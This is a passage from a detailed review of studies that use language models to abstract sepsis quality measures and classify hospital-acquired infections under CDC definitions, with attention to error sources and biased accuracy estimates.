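Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, built a system that fills in the whole SEP-1 form. *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures* (Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version. Ordinary program code follows the flowchart and takes laboratory results, vital signs and drug times from the record's tables. When a step depends on the notes, the software retrieves the six most relevant passages, each up to 1,000 characters, and sends them to a language model with a prompt for that task. The prompts contain CMS's guidance and some solved examples, so the method is few-shot rather than zero-shot.

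The pilot's results list 31 questions from the form, and the model helped answer 15 of them. Those 15 included whether the patient had severe sepsis, when it began, and whether a doctor had limited treatment to comfort care. The model, SOLAR 10.7B, is a small open model that fits on a single graphics card, and it was not fine-tuned on sepsis records. The code answered the fluid question without the model, even though the reason for giving less fluid may appear only in a note.

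The team tested the system on 100 cases that the hospital had reported to CMS between January and May 2022. Non-clinical analysts from an outside company had scored the cases, and nurses and a doctor had then checked the scores. The system agreed with the hospital's scores in 90 cases (kappa 0.82). This agreement rate does not show that the system is more reliable than the abstractors in the 2018 study, because they only scored cases that already belonged in the measure. In San Diego, 62 of the 100 cases fell outside the measure, so a system that excluded every case would have agreed with the hospital 62% of the time.

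A doctor who chairs the hospital's sepsis committee reviewed the ten disagreements and sided with the system in four. In two of these, the abstractor had overlooked or dismissed a sign of organ failure. Of the system's six errors, three came from missing data, such as blood pressure readings taken through an arterial line. In the other three, the system misdated an infection, put too much weight on a mention of palliative care, and too readily accepted a reason for late blood cultures. The doctor also checked a random tenth of the 90 agreed cases and confirmed them all. If the other agreed cases were also right, the system was correct in 94 of the 100 cases and the hospital's own process in 96.

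### What a majority vote can correct

For a later trial, the team switched to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024. They kept the written prompts but ran the model three times and took the majority answer. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The majority vote removes an error that appears in only one of the three runs.

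How much voting helps depends on whether the runs make the same mistakes. If each run is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of the three will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three always make the same mistake, the error rate stays at 10%. On a question where each run is wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error rate to about 65%, even when the errors are independent.

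In the pilot, the team ran the whole system three times and got identical verdicts on all 100 cases, so a vote would have corrected none of the six errors. More runs could not have supplied the missing blood pressure readings, and voting cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently, such as confusing palliative radiotherapy with comfort care. However, the pilot used a setting that kept randomness low, so voting may have helped more in the trial. The trial did not compare voting with a single run.

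### The 2026 randomised trial

In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors would meet SEP-1 more often if they got prompt feedback on their performance. Between December 2024 and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned all 66 eligible senior doctors at two San Diego emergency departments to one of two groups, so each patient's group depended on their doctor.

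The system scored every sepsis patient at discharge. Doctors in the feedback group received a congratulatory email if the case passed. If it failed, they received an email explaining why and how to improve their care or notes, and the head of the sepsis programme sometimes phoned them. Doctors in the control group heard about a case only if it was in the monthly sample of 20 for CMS, usually three to four months after discharge.

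The analysis covered 301 patients, 180 in the feedback group and 121 in the control group. The groups were uneven partly because shifts differed and some doctors left. Nine patients had no pass or fail verdict.

| | Feedback group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Passed SEP-1 | 145 of 175 (82.9%) | 82 of 117 (70.1%) |
| Failed on fluids | 3 | 16 |
| Failed on any other step | 27 | 19 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 36 (20.0%) | 25 (20.7%) |
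| Died within 30 days | 25 (13.9%) | 13 (10.7%) |

The gain in compliance was 13.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 23.4) after allowing for differences between doctors. The differences in deaths and intensive care admissions were not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on deaths in either direction.

The system's verdicts agreed with expert review in 92% of cases. Three experienced members of the team reviewed each case in the measure and made the final decision, so the compliance figures do not depend on the model alone. One of the three was the doctor who phoned colleagues in the feedback group, so he probably knew which group some patients were in.

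### How accurate was the system in the trial?

The three experts reviewed each case "for agreement with the system", so they were checking its verdict rather than scoring the chart independently. People who see an answer first may accept it too readily, as the coordinators in the cancer study sometimes seem to have done. The 92% therefore probably overstates how often the system would match experts who had not seen its verdict. The pilot's 90% is less open to this bias because the hospital had already reported its verdicts to CMS.

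The experts also reviewed only cases in the measure. If the system wrongly excluded a patient, they may never have seen the chart, so the 92% agreement rate is weak evidence about missed sepsis cases. Among the patients with a final verdict, 78% passed, and a system that passed everyone would have agreed with the experts that often. The agreement rate also doesn't show how many errors were false failures, which would have led to unwarranted criticism of doctors if nobody had checked.

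The team used the experts' corrections to improve the system during the trial. This made practical sense, but it meant that the same cases were used both to develop the system and to measure it. The 92% figure (roughly 88% to 95% allowing for chance) therefore does not describe any single version. If the team rescored old cases after correcting the system's errors on them, the figure is too high. If each case kept its original verdict, early mistakes may have made the figure lower than the final version would score. Only testing one unchanged version on new records would settle this. The rise from 90% to 92% is not evidence that the system improved, because the model, the mix of cases and the review method all changed.

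### Better care or better notes?

Nearly all of the gain in compliance came from the fluid step. When that step is excluded, 15.4% of cases in the feedback group failed, compared with 16.2% in the control group. Yet patients in the feedback group were not clearly more likely to receive the full volume of fluid. In that group, 54 of 73 patients received it, compared with 38 of 57 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

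These counts imply that 19 patients in each group received less than 30 mL/kg. Sixteen control cases failed on fluids, compared with three in the feedback group. Some of the others may have failed on an earlier step, but the most likely explanation is that doctors who received feedback learned to write down why they had given less fluid. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Hospitals also try to improve documentation without AI. *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures* (Nassem, 2025) describes a hospital that required staff to fill in a paper sepsis sheet after an order set and monthly education sheets had failed to raise compliance enough.

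Under SEP-1, a documented reason turns a fail into a pass, so better notes can correctly change the system's verdicts and raise a hospital's score without any change in treatment. Better notes may also have made the charts easier to score, so agreement could be lower at a hospital where doctors explain less.

Even a real improvement in SEP-1 compliance might not save lives. In a 2025 study of 590 patients, Rhee and colleagues found that those whose care met SEP-1 had 40% lower odds of dying in hospital, but the difference disappeared after they adjusted for how ill the patients were and how complicated their cases were.

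## Deciding whether a hospital infection meets the official definition

SEP-1 scores sepsis care. US hospitals also have to count the infections that patients acquire during their stay, and the rules are just as literal. Hospitals report these infections to the National Healthcare Safety Network (NHSN), the surveillance system of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Mason (2026) explains in *Can AI Improve Infection Prevention in Hospitals?* that a hospital can face financial or regulatory penalties if its rates are too high. Software flags patients who may have an infection, and specialists called infection preventionists then read each chart and decide whether the case meets the NHSN definition.

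### Why the verdict can differ from the diagnosis

Hospitals can compare their infection rates only if they all count infections in the same way. NHSN definitions therefore list the findings a case needs and the dates between which they must occur. A doctor can treat a suspected infection before every test is back, but a doctor's diagnosis is not enough to count it for surveillance. Under CDC's *Identifying Healthcare-associated Infections (HAI) for NHSN Surveillance* (2026), which sets the general timing rules, a diagnosis counts as evidence only in the definitions for ear infections and upper respiratory infections. Surgical wounds have separate rules.

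Applying the official definition often gives a different answer from judging the most likely clinical source. *Classifying pediatric central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Monteon, Harik and colleagues, 2025) covers 136 cases from 2024 in which a patient at a US children's hospital had bacteria in the blood and a central line, a catheter that ends in or near the heart or in a major blood vessel. Infection preventionists classified each case by the NHSN definition, then again by the most likely clinical source. The two answers agreed in 92 cases. Under the definition, 53 cases were central-line infections, but in 29 of those the preventionists thought another explanation was more likely, most often an infection elsewhere in the body. Monteon and colleagues suggest that such disagreement may be unusually common in children, who can't always describe the symptoms that a definition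 requires.

A model that reasons like a good doctor could therefore give many wrong surveillance verdicts.

### One bloodstream case, step by step

The rule for central line-associated bloodstream infections is in CDC's *Bloodstream Infection Event* (2026). In this invented case, the patient has no sign of infection apart from the entries below.

| Date | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Admitted to a ward; central line inserted |
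| 9 June | Temperature 38.6°C, tenderness over the bladder; urine sample grows *E. coli* at 60,000 colony-forming units (CFU) per mL; central line removed |
| 10 June | Blood sample grows *E. coli* |

*E. coli* is a recognised cause of disease, so one positive blood sample is enough to meet the organism requirement. *Staphylococcus epidermidis*, which lives on the skin and often contaminates samples, would need two positive samples from separate draws on the same or consecutive days, plus a fever above 38.0°C, chills or low blood pressure.

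The blood sample sets a seven-day window, from 7 to 13 June, and everything the definition requires must fall inside it. For *E. coli*, the blood sample is the only requirement, so the infection dates from 10 June. With the skin bacterium, the fever would count as the first required finding and move the date to 9 June. An infection counts as hospital-acquired if it dates from the third day in hospital or later, and 10 June is the tenth day. The line became eligible on its third day and stayed eligible through 10 June, the day after its removal, so an infection dating from 11 June would not have counted as a central-line infection.

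A bloodstream infection is not attributed to a central line if it came from an infection elsewhere, but that other infection must meet its own NHSN definition. For a urinary infection, the urine must contain at least 100,000 CFU per mL. Most doctors would probably diagnose this patient with a urinary infection that had spread to the blood. But the urine sample had only 60,000, so the urinary infection does not meet the definition and the hospital must report a central-line infection.

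Another category covers patients whose blood grows certain organisms, mostly from the gut, and who have either very few white blood cells or severe complications of a stem-cell transplant. These organisms may have entered the blood through a damaged gut lining. Hospitals still report such cases, but CDC leaves them out of its main measure of central-line infections.

The definitions also change, so the prompt needs to include the current text. The January 2026 revisions in CDC (2026), for example, lengthen the window for bone infections to 21 days and exclude bacteria spread by carriers such as ticks.

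### GPT-4 with two notes per patient

*Performance of a large language model for identifying central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Rodriguez-Nava, Egoryan and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of GPT-4 Turbo at Stanford, which had cleared the model for patient data in January 2024. The researchers selected 40 patients whose charts staff had already reviewed, 20 with a central-line infection and 20 without. The system limited the length of the input, so they pasted in only the blood results that had triggered the review and the last two progress notes from the seven-day window. There was no room for the text of the NHSN definition, so GPT-4 had to apply it using what it had learned in training.

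| | Two notes and blood results | With missing information added |
|---|---|---|
| Central-line infections identified (sensitivity) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Other cases ruled out (specificity) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Agreement with staff | 57.5% | 82.5% |

The first result is barely better than the 50% agreement with the staff expected by chance. But 11 of the 17 disagreements arose because the pasted text lacked something the staff had seen. In four cases, it omitted that the infection was present on admission, and in four others it left out relevant cultures from elsewhere in the body. In the remaining three, it did not show whether the line was still in place or whether the patient had signs such as fever. When the researchers supplied the missing facts, GPT-4 corrected its answer in 10 of the 11 cases.

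The improved figures are probably too favourable. The researchers added information only where GPT-4 had disagreed with the staff, so its score could hardly fall. A fair test would have used the fuller record for all 40 patients, including the 23 GPT-4 had already classified correctly, because the extra text might have caused new errors. The researchers also knew which facts mattered, while a system working alone would have to find them.

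The other six errors were mistakes of interpretation. In four, GPT-4 treated a skin or gut organism as an ordinary cause of disease. In another, it counted a temperature of 37.8°C with a fast heart rate as a fever. The rule requires more than 38.0°C, though a doctor might well have made the same call. In the last, it missed a central-line infection because it attributed the bacteria in the patient's blood to pancreatitis.

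A larger study gave an AI system CDC's definitions along with clinical data. In *Using generative artificial intelligence to identify central line-associated bloodstream infections* (Morgan, AlShanqeeti and colleagues, 2025), 24 infection-control nurses and doctors at 11 hospitals reviewed 220 past cases. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the hospital's original decision or the ruling of a two-expert panel, which settled disagreements. The AI system alone was right in 90.0% of cases, and reviewers who used it were right in 93.2%. Experts who repeated the review without AI were right in 88.2% of the 110 cases they saw. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the results suggest that the system differed from the original verdict about as often as a second expert would. Reviewers took a median of 14 minutes per case with AI and 25 without it.

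### Why rare infections produce so many false alarms

Stanford connected GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, directly to its medical records to look for surgical infections. In *Use of a large language model integrated within the electronic medical record*, Miranti, Keyes and colleagues (2026) ran it on 5,299 operations from 2023. The model searched the notes for NHSN's criteria for infections of the skin, the deeper tissue and the organs or spaces beneath, but did not have access to laboratory results or scans. Human reviewers had found 146 infections among these operations.

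| | Infection found by staff | No infection found by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by GPT-4o-mini | 146 | 1,576 |
| Not flagged | 0 | 3,577 |

The model found all 146 infections, a sensitivity of 100%. It correctly ruled out infection in 3,577 of the 5,153 operations without one, a specificity of 69.4%. Only 146 of the 1,722 charts it flagged had a real infection, a positive predictive value of 8.5%, or about one in twelve. If staff read only the flagged charts, they would read 1,722 instead of 5,299, a reduction of 67.5%, which Miranti and colleagues report as 66%.

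The predictive value is low mostly because infections were rare. Only 2.8% of the operations led to one, so even a modest error rate among the other 97.2% produces far more false alarms than there are infections. The next table holds the model's sensitivity and specificity constant and varies only the share of 10,000 operations that led to an infection.

| Share with an infection | True infections flagged | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
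|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 1,529 | 76.6% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2,753 | 26.6% |
| 2.8% (as at Stanford) | 276 | 2,974 | 8.5% |
| 1% | 100 | 3,028 | 3.2% |

The model would have needed a specificity of about 97% for half its flags to be correct at Stanford's infection rate. The table also shows why a test on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, such as the bloodstream pilot, is a poor guide to how many false alarms a hospital would get in routine use.

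To find out what had misled the model, the researchers read 50 of the false alarms and found three common causes:

- The model mistook harmless collections of fluid after surgery, called seromas, for infections.
- It took words such as "discharge" or "output" as signs of infection, even when the note described the fluid as bloody or clear.
- It counted infections that the operation had been meant to treat.

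All three are plausible readings of a note. Wound drainage often means infection, but whether a case meets the definition depends on the kind of fluid and when the infection began.

Although the measured sensitivity was perfect, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 97.5%, because there were 146 infections. The staff had also found those infections with the help of Epic's own filter for suspicious charts, so any infection that both the filter and the staff missed would appear in the table as a false alarm or a correct "no". The 66% saving applies to a hospital where staff now read every chart. Stanford's staff already use the filter, and Miranti and colleagues acknowledge that the figure may be an overestimate. The infection preventionists did see one benefit, which was more confidence that "a no is really a no".

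### Cardiac devices: finding the infection and dating it

Filtering the charts first makes infections more common among those that remain. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) took this approach to infections of pacemakers and other implanted heart devices. Basnet, Mull and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging a large language model to support expansion of surveillance activities*, began with 12,927 procedures from July 2021 to September 2023. An older machine-learning tool, which combines coded data with searches for phrases in the notes, gave 334 of them at least a 10% chance of infection. In earlier work, about 74% of the cases it flagged were real. In a group with that share of infections, even a screen no more specific than Stanford's surgical one would be correct in about 90% of its flags, although the remaining non-cases would probably be harder to rule out.

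Staff reviewed all 334 charts by hand. The researchers then gave GPT-4o the notes of 50 patients with an infection and 50 without, from 71 medical centres. The model first had to extract the symptoms, cultures, treatments and dates, then decide whether the patient had an infection and whether the procedure had caused it. To count for surveillance, an infection had to occur within 90 days of the procedure and not be present beforehand.

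GPT-4o recognised all 50 infections and wrongly identified none among the other 50 patients. It was less accurate on timing and cause. It got the sequence of events right in 42 of the 50 infected patients, and of the 46 infections caused by the procedure, it correctly linked 39 to it. The other four infections predated the procedure, and in such cases the device surgery may have been part of the treatment. Basnet and colleagues put the overall sensitivity at 82%, counting dates and attribution as well as detection.

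This is partly because their definition counted any infection that a doctor had diagnosed and treated, so the answer was often written in the notes. But there may be no single note stating that an infection began 70 days after one operation and before another. The model has to identify the right procedure, find the first sign of infection and put the two in order, and a mistake about either date can change the result.

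At first, GPT-4o gave the correct procedure date for 43 of the 50 infected patients, and more specific instructions about dates raised that number. One culture date remained wrong because another health system had taken the sample and the VA notes did not include it. The researchers apparently refined the prompts on some of the same charts they used for scoring, and people had selected the relevant notes by hand. Both would make the results look better than they would be on new, unfiltered records. Each review took 5 to 7 minutes with GPT-4o, including copying notes, compared with about 25 minutes by hand.

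### GPT-5.1 with the definitions in front of it

The hospital tests don't show how well a stronger model would apply the rules if no information were missing. For *Hidden failure modes of large language models in healthcare-associated infection surveillance* (2026), Alzyood, Veldhuis and colleagues wrote 70 short cases about five kinds of hospital infection. Under the 2025 NHSN definitions, 28 cases were infections and 42 were not. They uploaded the definitions to GPT-5.1 Thinking, a version of OpenAI's model meant for harder problems, and asked about every case with three different prompts. They report running the test in October 2025.

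| Prompt | What it required | Correct verdicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A yes or no with a brief reason | 55 of 70 | 78.6% |
| Structured | Summarise the findings, list the criteria met and not met, then decide | 62 of 70 | 88.6% |
| Constrained | Check each rule explicitly, then give a strict yes or no | 67 of 70 | 95.7% |

Prompt wording also affects other chart-review tasks, but here changing it mainly reduced false alarms. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.1 wrongly reported an infection in 14 of the 42 cases without one and missed one real infection. With the constrained prompt, it raised three false alarms and missed no infections. The difference in results between the structured and constrained prompts could be due to chance.

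Alzyood and colleagues read the model's explanations for its 26 wrong answers and found three recurring kinds of error. In some cases, the model gave a clinically plausible answer instead of following the rule. One patient on a ventilator seemed to have pneumonia, but the chest X-ray showed no definite new consolidation, the dense area that pneumonia causes in the lung. GPT-5.1 described the X-ray as uncertain but still reported ventilator-associated pneumonia with two of the three prompts.

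GPT-5.1 also treated numbers and dates as flexible. In one case, staff had removed the central line three days before bacteria appeared in the blood, so the infection could not count as a central-line infection. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.1 overlooked the removal date. With the structured prompt, it described the dates correctly but still reported a central-line infection. The constrained prompt corrected every error of this kind.

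Errors about the source of an infection were harder to fix by changing the prompt. One patient had *Klebsiella* bacteria in the blood, abdominal pain and a scan that pointed to an infection in the abdomen, but GPT-5.1 attributed the infection to the central line with all three prompts. It did the same for a patient with gut bacteria in the blood and very few white blood cells. The researchers scored that answer as wrong because the case belonged in the special category for a damaged gut lining. This error is less clear-cut because CDC still collects such cases as central line-associated and only excludes them from its main measure.

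The researchers wrote these synthetic cases to include all the relevant facts in order, so GPT-5.1 never had to search a long chart, reconcile contradictory notes or detect missing results. Alzyood and colleagues call their accuracy figures an upper bound for practice. In one way the test was harder than routine work, because they designed 20 of the 70 cases to probe difficult exceptions. The sample was also small. GPT-5.1 got 67 of 70 cases correct, so its true accuracy on cases like these could plausibly be from 88% to 99%.

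Nobody appears to have published a test of a later model on the same range of definitions. GPT-5.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, and GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are even older, so these error rates do not establish the limit of current models. The Stanford pilot's worst result came largely from missing information, which a stronger model could not have supplied.

Some of the remaining errors can be fixed without a better language model. Ordinary code can check whether a urine count reaches 100,000 or whether a line came out more than a day before an infection. Hospitals have used such programs for years. In *First results of a national deployment*, a fully automated algorithm for bloodstream infections in Swiss intensive care units had a sensitivity of 86.5% and a specificity of 95.3%. These programs work less well when the information they need exists only in the notes.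 Van der Werff, van Rooden and colleagues (2025) write in *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* that developers of fully automated systems often remove symptoms from the definition because hospitals rarely record them in a form that code can use. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Nordman, Najjuuko and colleagues (2026) combined fixed rules with a language model to identify urinary infections.

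## Catheter-associated urinary infections: dividing the work between model and fixed rules

A urinary catheter is a tube that drains the bladder, and each day it stays in place carries a 3% to 7% risk of infection. The official definition of a catheter-associated urinary infection has three parts: a catheter, a urine culture and a symptom. Software can usually check the first two from a hospital's tables, according to *Automating surveillance for healthcare-associated infections*. Symptoms other than fever mostly appear only in the notes. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis, Nordman and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for symptoms in the notes and ordinary program code to do the rest.

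### Culture, catheter days and symptoms

For adults, CDC's *Urinary Tract Infection Events* (2026) requires all of the following:

- a urine culture with no more than two species, including a bacterium at 100,000 CFU per mL or more
- a catheter that had been in place for more than two consecutive days on the date of the infection, and that was still in place that day or came out the day before
- at least one symptom: fever above 38.0°C, tenderness above the pubic bone, or pain or tenderness over the kidneys. Urgent, frequent or painful urination counts only when no catheter is in place, because a catheter can cause all three.

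The seven-day window is centred on the urine sample, and the infection date is the date of the sample or the symptom, whichever came first. Catheter days are calendar days, and the count restarts only after a full day without a catheter.

The wording of a note matters here too, because "flank pain" counts as kidney pain but "low back pain" does not. Tenderness does not count as a symptom if it has another recognised cause, but fever counts whatever its cause. A patient whose doctor attributes a fever to pneumonia still meets the symptom requirement.

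Because the infection date depends on the symptoms, the model can create a false case if it misses one. Suppose a patient who has been in hospital for a week gets a catheter on 1 May. A doctor notes tenderness above the pubic bone on 2 May, a urine sample from 4 May grows enough bacteria, and the temperature chart shows a fever on 5 May. The infection dates from 2 May, the catheter's second day, so it is not catheter-associated. If the model misses the doctor's note, the code will date the infection from 4 May and wrongly count it as catheter-associated.

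### Six ways to reach a verdict

The hospital's existing software flagged patients with a catheter and a positive urine culture for the infection preventionists to review. The study used the first flagged case for each patient from January 2021 to June 2024, and excluded cases with more than two organisms or missing catheter dates. Of the remaining 919 cases, the preventionists had confirmed 291 as infections. The study did not include infections that the software missed.

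The simplest method took fever from the temperature table. The second added a search for set phrases in flowsheets, the forms on which staff record routine observations. Three hybrid methods added symptoms that GPT-4o found in the notes, and differed only in how much of each note the model received. In the last method, GPT-4o made the final decision itself, using a step-by-step version of the definition. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published percentages.

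| Method | Infections missed (of 291) | False alarms (of 628) | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever alone | 65 | 18 | 77.7% | 97.1% | 84.5% |
| Fever and keywords | 57 | 30 | 80.4% | 95.2% | 84.3% |
| Rules, with GPT-4o reading whole notes | 33 | 85 | 88.7% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
| Rules, with GPT-4o and embedding-based retrieval | 47 | 39 | 83.9% | 93.8% | 85.0% |
| Rules, with GPT-4o and CLEAR retrieval | 29 | 41 | 90.0% | 93.5% | 88.2% |
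| GPT-4o deciding alone | 33 | 86 | 88.7% | 86.3% | 81.3% |

Judging by fever alone gave 83 wrong verdicts, fewer than any other method except the CLEAR hybrid, which gave 70. GPT-4o was useful mainly for infections without a recorded fever. CLEAR found 28 more infections than the keyword rules but raised 11 more false alarms. Nordman and colleagues did not test the differences statistically and caution that small ones may be due to chance.

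In the last row, GPT-4o received a prepared summary with the culture result, a dated list of symptoms and the catheter dates, so the row does not test how well it reads a chart unaided. It scored almost the same as the hybrid that read whole notes, missing the same number of infections and raising one more false alarm. If both used the same list of symptoms, as the similar results suggest, GPT-4o applied the rule about as well as the code did, and the errors came from the list. The study is therefore weak evidence that code applies this rule more accurately than a model does. Code still has the advantage of showing staff exactly which condition a case failed.

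GPT-4o also had little need to check the bacterial count, because the flagging software had already done so. Alzyood and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on this task with their invented cases. Across the three prompts, 39 of its 42 verdicts on urinary infections were correct, and all three errors involved the urine culture. It wrongly accepted counts of 80,000 and 40,000, and a sample of mixed bacteria that the definition excludes.

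### How CLEAR and embedding-based retrieval choose passages

Clinical Entity Augmented Retrieval (CLEAR) comes from a Stanford team, who describe it in Lopez, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), *Clinical entity augmented retrieval for clinical information extraction*. The Barnes-Jewish version has four steps:

1. A small language model lists every medical term in the note.
2. A second small model turns each term, and each symptom in the definition, into an embedding. The software keeps the terms whose cosine similarity to a symptom is at least 0.85. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths, and it equals 1 when they point in the same direction.
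3. The software adds synonyms from a public medical thesaurus, the Unified Medical Language System, and keywords that the researchers chose by hand.
4. It searches the note for all these terms and cuts out the 150 words before and after each match. GPT-4o reads only these excerpts.

Embedding-based retrieval, which RECTIFIER used for the heart failure trial, compares whole passages instead of single terms. At Barnes-Jewish, it returned the five closest passages of about 200 words for each symptom, and another model then ranked them by relevance.

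When a long note mentions "CVA tenderness" (tenderness at the costovertebral angle, over the kidneys) once, in the middle of a physical examination, CLEAR will find the phrase if it is on the list of terms and return the text around it. Embedding-based retrieval may miss it. The phrase is a small part of a passage that is mostly about the heart, lungs and abdomen, so five other passages may rank higher, and then GPT-4o will not receive it. Embedding-based retrieval also returns five passages even if the note mentions no symptoms, while CLEAR can return nothing.

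### Why CLEAR did best

The original Stanford study supports this explanation. Lopez and colleagues used both methods to extract 13 facts, such as depression or homelessness, from the notes of patients treated for opioid addiction. With GPT-4, the average F1 score was 0.97 for CLEAR, 0.90 for whole notes and 0.88 for embedding-based retrieval. The two retrieval methods found much the same text, but embedding-based retrieval tended to rank the important passages lower. It improved when the researchers increased the number of passages it returned.

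Lopez and colleagues also credit CLEAR's shorter excerpts, because models often reason worse over long texts. But when they lengthened the excerpts until CLEAR sent the model more text than embedding-based retrieval did, CLEAR's score rose slightly. Choosing the right passages therefore seems to matter more than keeping them short.

Nordman and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o did worse with whole notes because models tend to miss information in the middle of a long text. That would explain missed symptoms, but GPT-4o missed only four more infections with whole notes than CLEAR did. The larger difference was in false alarms, with 85 from whole notes and 41 from CLEAR. Whole notes contain more complaints unrelated to the bladder, and more old ones copied from earlier notes, so GPT-4o probably had more chances to count the wrong symptom.

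### What the errors were

The researchers reviewed the charts behind all 70 of the CLEAR hybrid's apparent errors.

| Apparent error | Reason | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed infection (29) | Symptom absent from the notes and flowsheets supplied | 15 |
| | Catheter dates did not meet the definition, so "no" was correct | 7 |
| | Catheter came out earlier on the day of the symptom | 6 |
| | Findings did not all fall within the window, so "no" was correct | 1 |
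| False alarm (41) | Case did meet the definition, so "yes" was correct | 32 |
| | GPT-4o counted a symptom with another cause | 7 |
| | Bacterial count far too low | 1 |
| | Infection present on admission | 1 |

In eight of the 29 apparent misses, the hybrid was right because the preventionists had counted a case that did not meet the definition. The other 21 probably had little to do with GPT-4o's reading ability. In 15, the preventionists identified a symptom that was not in the text GPT-4o received. It may have been in another type of note, or the preventionists may have inferred more than the chart stated. The other six came from the code, which worked in whole days. If a patient's catheter came out in the morning and urination was painful that afternoon, the symptom should count, but the code ignored it because it treated the catheter as present all day. Recording the time of removal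 would fix this, whereas a stronger model would not.

A better model might have avoided the seven false alarms in which GPT-4o misjudged the cause of a symptom. In one, it counted back pain from a broken vertebra as a symptom of infection, and in another it mistook heavy urine output from a diuretic for urgency.

The other apparent false alarms were 32 infections that the preventionists had missed. The published review does not explain why, but some preventionists may have dismissed a fever because the patient had another illness, which the definition does not allow. Changes in the definition could also account for some of the disagreement, because the researchers coded the January 2025 edition and the cases date from 2021 to 2024.

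### Why rechecking only the disagreements flatters the model

Nordman and colleagues also recalculated the CLEAR hybrid's accuracy after correcting the 40 verdicts the preventionists had got wrong. Their results table gives an adjusted sensitivity of 93.3% and specificity of 98.5%, while the abstract gives 93.6% and 98.6%. The counts in the error review (294 of 315 infections and 595 of 604 other cases) match the table.

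Both pairs of figures are probably too favourable. The reviewers reread only the 70 charts on which the hybrid and the preventionists disagreed, so their corrections could only turn the hybrid's apparent errors into correct answers. In the other 849 cases, any mistake that both made went unnoticed and counted as a success.

The FDA, the US medical regulator, advises companies not to report accuracy calculated in this way, and illustrates the problem with 220 invented patients. A new test finds 44 of the 51 who have a disease, a sensitivity of 86%. But if researchers compare it with an imperfect older test and recheck only the nine disagreements, the new test appears to find 45 of 46, or 98%. The recheck leaves out the six patients whom both tests missed.

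The FDA guidance adds that even settling disputed cases by coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. For the 70 disputed cases at Barnes-Jewish, coin flips would have given the hybrid an expected sensitivity of about 95% and specificity of about 97%. That sensitivity is higher than the real review produced.

The hybrid and the preventionists agreed that 587 patients had no infection. If both were wrong about 12 of them, the adjusted sensitivity would fall from 93.3% to 89.9%, slightly below the original figure, and the improvement would disappear. That many shared errors is plausible, since the preventionists missed at least 32 infections elsewhere in the sample.

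The review found many errors in the preventionists' verdicts, and the hybrid was right in 40 of the 70 disputes. To estimate the hybrid's true accuracy, the reviewers would also have had to reread some of the cases where it and the preventionists agreed, as the San Diego sepsis team did. The same caution may apply to a smaller study, Alshanqeeti, Coffey and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence vs Experts*. Its AI system correctly identified 20 of 21 catheter-associated infections and correctly ruled out 16 of 21 other cases. The share correctly ruled out rose to 90% after experts reviewed the system's output.

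### Would it work at another hospital?

Nobody fine-tuned GPT-4o for this task, but people made many of the decisions around it. They wrote the code for the definition, the phrases for searching flowsheets and the extra keywords for CLEAR. After consulting the preventionists, they also chose five types of note: admission, progress, consultation and emergency notes, and discharge summaries. The 0.85 threshold came from the Stanford team, who had chosen it by trial and error on other notes and questions. Nordman and colleagues do not describe a separate development set, so they may have adjusted some of these choices on the cases they used to measure accuracy.

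The code for the definition should work at any US hospital that records catheter dates reliably, since all of them report under the same rules. The choice of notes and flowsheet phrases depends more on the individual hospital. Van der Werff and colleagues describe an earlier text-search program for these infections that worked well at one large hospital, but they note that its reliance on local record-keeping could prevent its use elsewhere. *Implementation of an adaptable semi-automated nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia (nvHAP) surveillance system* reports that six of the seven Swiss hospitals that adopted a shared algorithm for detecting pneumonia had to adapt it.

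CLEAR may transfer better than a fixed list of keywords because it takes many of its search terms from the notes, including local abbreviations. In the Stanford study, GPT-4's average F1 score fell from 0.97 to 0.86 when the researchers removed that step and relied on synonyms from the thesaurus and GPT-4.

A new hospital would also have to decide how to use the classifications. At Barnes-Jewish, each preventionist spends up to six hours a week on these infections. Reading only the 303 charts that the CLEAR hybrid marked as infections would cut the number of charts to review by about two thirds, but the hospital would miss 29 infections that its staff had reported, or 21 after the corrections. Nordman and colleagues consider 90% sensitivity too low for surveillance. Giving GPT-4o more types of note might recover some of the missed cases, but it would also add unrelated symptoms that the model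 could misread.

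## Confirming diagnoses from summaries of coded data

The hospital systems described so far relied on clinical notes. Much medical research has to rely on coded data alone, because insurance claims contain no notes and outside researchers often cannot access hospital notes. Codes miss many real cases, as the Japanese kidney injury study showed. They also record diseases that patients never had.

### Why a code does not prove a disease

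Ryan (2026), in *Phenotype Aphril Week 2*, presents coded records of patients with possible heart attacks, each with a language model's verdict. The session was part of a programme run by Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), an international research network. Three of the patients show how codes can mislead:

- One patient's emergency visit had a heart attack as the primary diagnosis. Staff recorded an ECG and tested for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. But there was no hospital admission or heart treatment, and the record also lists gastritis and a drug for stomach acid. The model judged that doctors had suspected a heart attack and ruled it out.
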